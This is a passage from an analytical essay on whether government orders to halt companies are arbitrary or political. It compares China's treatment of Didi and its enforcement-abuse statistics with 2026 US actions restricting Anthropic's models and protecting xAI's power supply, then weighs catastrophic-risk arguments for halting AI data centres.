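The method is still in use. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026) announces a two-month national campaign against people who maliciously spread information about companies. Beijing presents this campaign as help for business, so companies can benefit from it as well as be targeted by it.

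### What reasons Didi received

An order is arbitrary if it follows no rule that the company could have known, or if officials treat similar companies differently without good reason. It is political if officials choose the target for its opinions, loyalty or connections. A county that fines a company to balance its budget acts arbitrarily but not necessarily politically.

It can be hard to tell which kind of order officials have given, as the case of the ride-hailing company Didi shows. In July 2021 the CAC began a cybersecurity investigation of Didi, two days after the company listed its shares in New York. Two days after that, the CAC told app stores to remove Didi's app, saying only that the company had seriously broken the rules on collecting personal information. Existing users could still book rides.

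The CAC gave detailed reasons more than a year later, in July 2022, when it fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). It listed 16 violations, such as collecting screenshots from users' photo albums and too much facial data from passengers. It also accused Didi of endangering national security but did not explain how.

These are serious grounds for a penalty, but the timing may have another explanation. Zhang cites a Wall Street Journal report that regulators had suggested Didi delay its share listing, so they may have been punishing it for going ahead. A court could have asked whether the CAC would have removed the app even if Didi had delayed the listing.

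Didi never sued. It needed the CAC's approval to return to the app stores, and did not get it until January 2023. Zhang notes that few Chinese companies challenge the government in court and that most cooperate, as Alibaba did when it thanked regulators after they fined it almost $2.8 billion. The finality clause in the Data Security Law did not prevent Didi from challenging the removal, because the law took effect about two months after the removal.

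### Beijing's own figures on abusive enforcement

The Chinese government accepts that local officials misuse their powers over companies. In March 2025 it launched a national drive against excessive inspections, arbitrary fines, improper seizures and enforcement for profit. *China rectifies 66,000 improper enterprise-related law enforcement cases* (Yang, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had corrected more than 66,000 cases and helped companies recover 30.7 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). The total may overstate proven abuse, because *China curbs excessive policing of enterprises* (Yang, 2026) describes the 66,000 as tip-offs that the authorities had addressed.

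The average recovery was about 465,000 yuan ($68,000), so most of the cases were probably much smaller than the closure of a data centre. The authorities corrected more than 440 cases in which officials had improperly sealed or seized property, and released nearly 2 billion yuan, or about 4.5 million yuan per case. These cases are the most relevant, since a company cannot run servers that officials have sealed. The published results do not include the number of businesses that officials had wrongly suspended.

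Money seems to have motivated many of the abuses. The authorities investigated more than 5,500 cases of improper fines, worth 790 million yuan, and removed performance targets linked to income from fines. They also reviewed more than 600 cases in which officials had improperly pursued companies outside their own area. A county with a budget deficit could see a profitable data centre as a source of income, even if no county official cared about the owner's politics.

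Prosecutors, who in China supervise how other agencies apply the law, also handled more than 19,000 cases of unlawful enforcement involving businesses between March and December 2025, according to China Daily's *Judicial oversight safeguards businesses* (2026). Companies and individuals can also use administrative reconsideration. Xinhua's *China makes headway in administration of justice in 2025* (2026) puts the number of these cases in 2025 at more than 1.11 million. The Ministry of Justice counted 90 percent of them as "resolved substantially", but that figure does not measure how many complainants won.

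All these figures come from the government, which has an interest in showing success but little reason to invent abuses by its own officials. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence that the problem is widespread. Hu Weilie, a vice-minister of justice, said that improper penalties and disorderly enforcement continued.

The attempted correction may help. The ministry reports 34 percent fewer inspections, and more than 300,000 unqualified enforcement staff have lost or changed their jobs. A data centre that faces fewer inspections has less to fear when an official makes an informal suggestion. But Beijing has mostly restrained local officials through another top-down campaign, which does not help a company that Beijing itself wants to close. The government also handled more than 1,700 cases of officials failing to enforce the law. An official who could get into trouble either for acting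 or for not acting might well wait for instructions, which Zhang blames for late intervention.

### Did the United States single out Anthropic?

American critics make a similar complaint about the June 2026 order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that companies should know the rules in advance and have a chance to adjust to them, and that officials should act only under clear authority. It adds that the government should treat similar cases the same way, so if advanced hacking ability was the problem, other AI companies should have received letters too. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same point about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which officials left alone even though the reported technique also worked on it. R Street calls Anthropic a "disfavored firm" because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

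One official responded to the comparison by telling Axios that other models did not pass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. This could be a good reason, because the same trick is more dangerous on a more capable model. But the government did not publish the bar or the test results behind it, so another developer could not tell whether its next model would be above it.

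Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. Sacks had repeatedly accused Anthropic of spreading fear to influence regulation, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), so he is not a neutral witness. A White House official also told Axios that the disputes were unrelated.

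Semafor reports a second security motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the case involved a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without any threat of export controls. If officials acted partly for this reason, fixing the flaw that Amazon reported would not have been enough to satisfy them.

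Other comments support the critics. One official told Axios that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic a chance, and complained, "They screwed us". The administration regarded a cybersecurity expert who helped the company as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if Anthropic could not perfect its safeguards, the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

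The evidence that the controls were revenge is fairly weak. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and would not obviously gain from a shutdown, and officials checked it with the National Security Agency. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls after a review. OpenAI also held back a model that month when officials asked.

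The case that the order was arbitrary is much stronger. Officials seem to have punished the company for not cooperating, and no statute allows export controls to be imposed because of an AI company's tone in phone calls. A developer that wants to avoid a similar order would learn more from the officials' anonymous complaints than from the law they cited.

### The government's help for xAI

On 15 June, three days after the letter to Anthropic, the US Justice Department cited national security as a reason to keep computers running. It asked the Mississippi judge to let it join the NAACP's case against xAI and to dismiss the case. The department argued in its filing that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026).

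The turbines power a data centre that supports xAI's chatbot, Grok. The government said that Grok was one of only three AI models able to support critical military operations, and that American forces had used it to select targets in the war with Iran. Coleman (2026), in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*, explains why the request was unusual. The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters, but blocks such a suit if the federal or state government is already suing the polluter. The Justice Department normally relies on that rule. Neither government had sued xAI, so the department claimed a general power to end a case it thought should not go ahead.

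It compared the case to suits over fraud against the government, which the Justice Department can dismiss even if the person who brought them objects. Coleman finds the comparison weak because the fraud law expressly gives the department that power. The plaintiffs in a pollution case must also show that they were harmed themselves, so they are not simply suing on the government's behalf.

Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case on 19 October but refused to dismiss it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would let the government end a citizen's suit on its own (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). She also wrote that she did not consider the national security concerns relevant to the case (quoted in Truthout, *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). On 30 October she rejected xAI's argument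 that turbines on trailers are mobile and so need no permit. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects appeals on these questions (*Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*, 2026).

The turbines kept running throughout. The complaint concerned at least 27 of them in April, and by October the dispute covered 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). State regulators had allowed temporary turbines to run for up to 12 months, then gave some of them five more months.

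Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing the NAACP, accused the administration of going out of its way to shield Musk's company. Musk was a major donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, so the suspicion is understandable. But the military's reliance on Grok is a plausible reason to protect its power supply, and there is no similar suit against a company the administration dislikes for comparison. Within four days, the government cited security both to restrict one company's models and to protect another's electricity. Both decisions could have been right, but outsiders can't tell without the government's evidence.

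### Do weak checks cause political use?

Weak checks and political orders could go together for two reasons. Officials who expect no judge to examine an order may feel free to misuse their power, or leaders who want to use power politically may make sure that courts and hearings are weak. If only the second explanation is true, adding a hearing to the law will change little, because the same leaders will find a way around it.

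Zhang's account supports the second explanation for China. She treats hierarchy as the system's main feature and the other features as partly results of it. On that view, concentrated power produces both the harsh campaigns and companies' fear of suing. China's written law already gives an operator a hearing before a punitive shutdown and the right to sue, but neither helped the mine owners much.

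Some evidence supports the first explanation too. *Judicial Independence, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration* (Ernest Liu, Yi Lu, Wenwei Peng and Shaoda Wang, 2022) compares Chinese courts before and after a reform that moved control of their budgets and staff away from local governments. The comparison was possible because different areas adopted the reform at different times. It finds that courts favoured local companies less after the reform. The Party remained in charge throughout, so the improvement must have come from a smaller change than a new political system. However, the cases were mostly lawsuits between companies, and a judge may be more willing to rule against a local factory than against an order from Beijing.

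The American cases also allow a rough comparison, because the same administration dealt with Anthropic twice in 2026 and officials' attitudes towards the company had probably not changed much between February and June. The Pentagon dispute went through ordinary judicial review, and a California judge blocked the President's ban after 27 days. The June order relied on a law that excludes most review, and no court ruled on it. Review did not prevent the first attempt, but it limited the damage, even though the appeals court in Washington upheld the other Pentagon designation.

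Governments do not always weaken checks for political ends. Congress exempted export controls from most court review for ordinary reasons, such as protecting secrets and foreign policy, long before anyone used the controls against a chatbot. But an official with worse motives can later use the same power. Officials in China and the United States can also choose which of their powers to use, so a country's average level of protection may matter less than the protection under its least-checked power.

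More procedure can even give politicians more chances to interfere if it consists of permits that a company needs before it can operate, rather than hearings or court cases in which officials must defend a refusal. Coleman points out that an American energy project needs dozens of approvals, so a president can stop a project much more easily than get one built. The Obama administration withheld an easement from the Dakota Access oil pipeline after approving the project, and the Trump administration ordered work to stop on offshore wind farms that already had permits.

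### Can a catastrophic risk justify wrongful halts?

Some people would accept all these abuses for the sake of safety. They can argue that if an AI system could cause a catastrophe, it is better to halt many harmless data centres than to miss the dangerous one.

The arithmetic supports them when the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a program on the 10,000 chips in the earlier example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage within ten days. Waiting ten days for a hearing would have an expected cost of $100 million, while a mistaken 18-day halt would cost the operator $8.64 million. Officials should therefore stop the chips at once, even though the halt will almost certainly prove unnecessary.

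This is a good argument against a prior hearing in such a case, but it does not justify dropping the later checks. If officials halt the chips on Monday and a hearing on Thursday shows that the order was a mistake, the operator loses $1.44 million instead of $8.64 million, and the danger has not increased in the meantime. Publishing reasons and paying compensation would not restart anything dangerous either. The argument is stronger against interim relief, because a judge could wrongly allow the machines to restart. For the most serious risks, a legislature could require the operator to produce strong technical evidence before a judge allows a restart, while still letting the case be heard.

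An official can justify almost any halt by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and a company cannot easily disprove a claimed 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. If nobody independent checks the official's estimate of the risk, an official who wants to hurt a competitor or a critic can use the same calculation as one who sincerely fears a disaster.

Political control can also leave a dangerous system running. The argument for tolerating wrongful halts depends on officials also stopping the dangerous systems. But officials who can halt a company because they dislike it can also spare one because its owner is a friend, its taxes support the county or the army relies on its software. The NAACP could challenge the protection of xAI because the Clean Air Act let private citizens sue when the government would not act. A law on dangerous AI could give outsiders a similar right to demand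 a halt, though they would first need to know about the danger.
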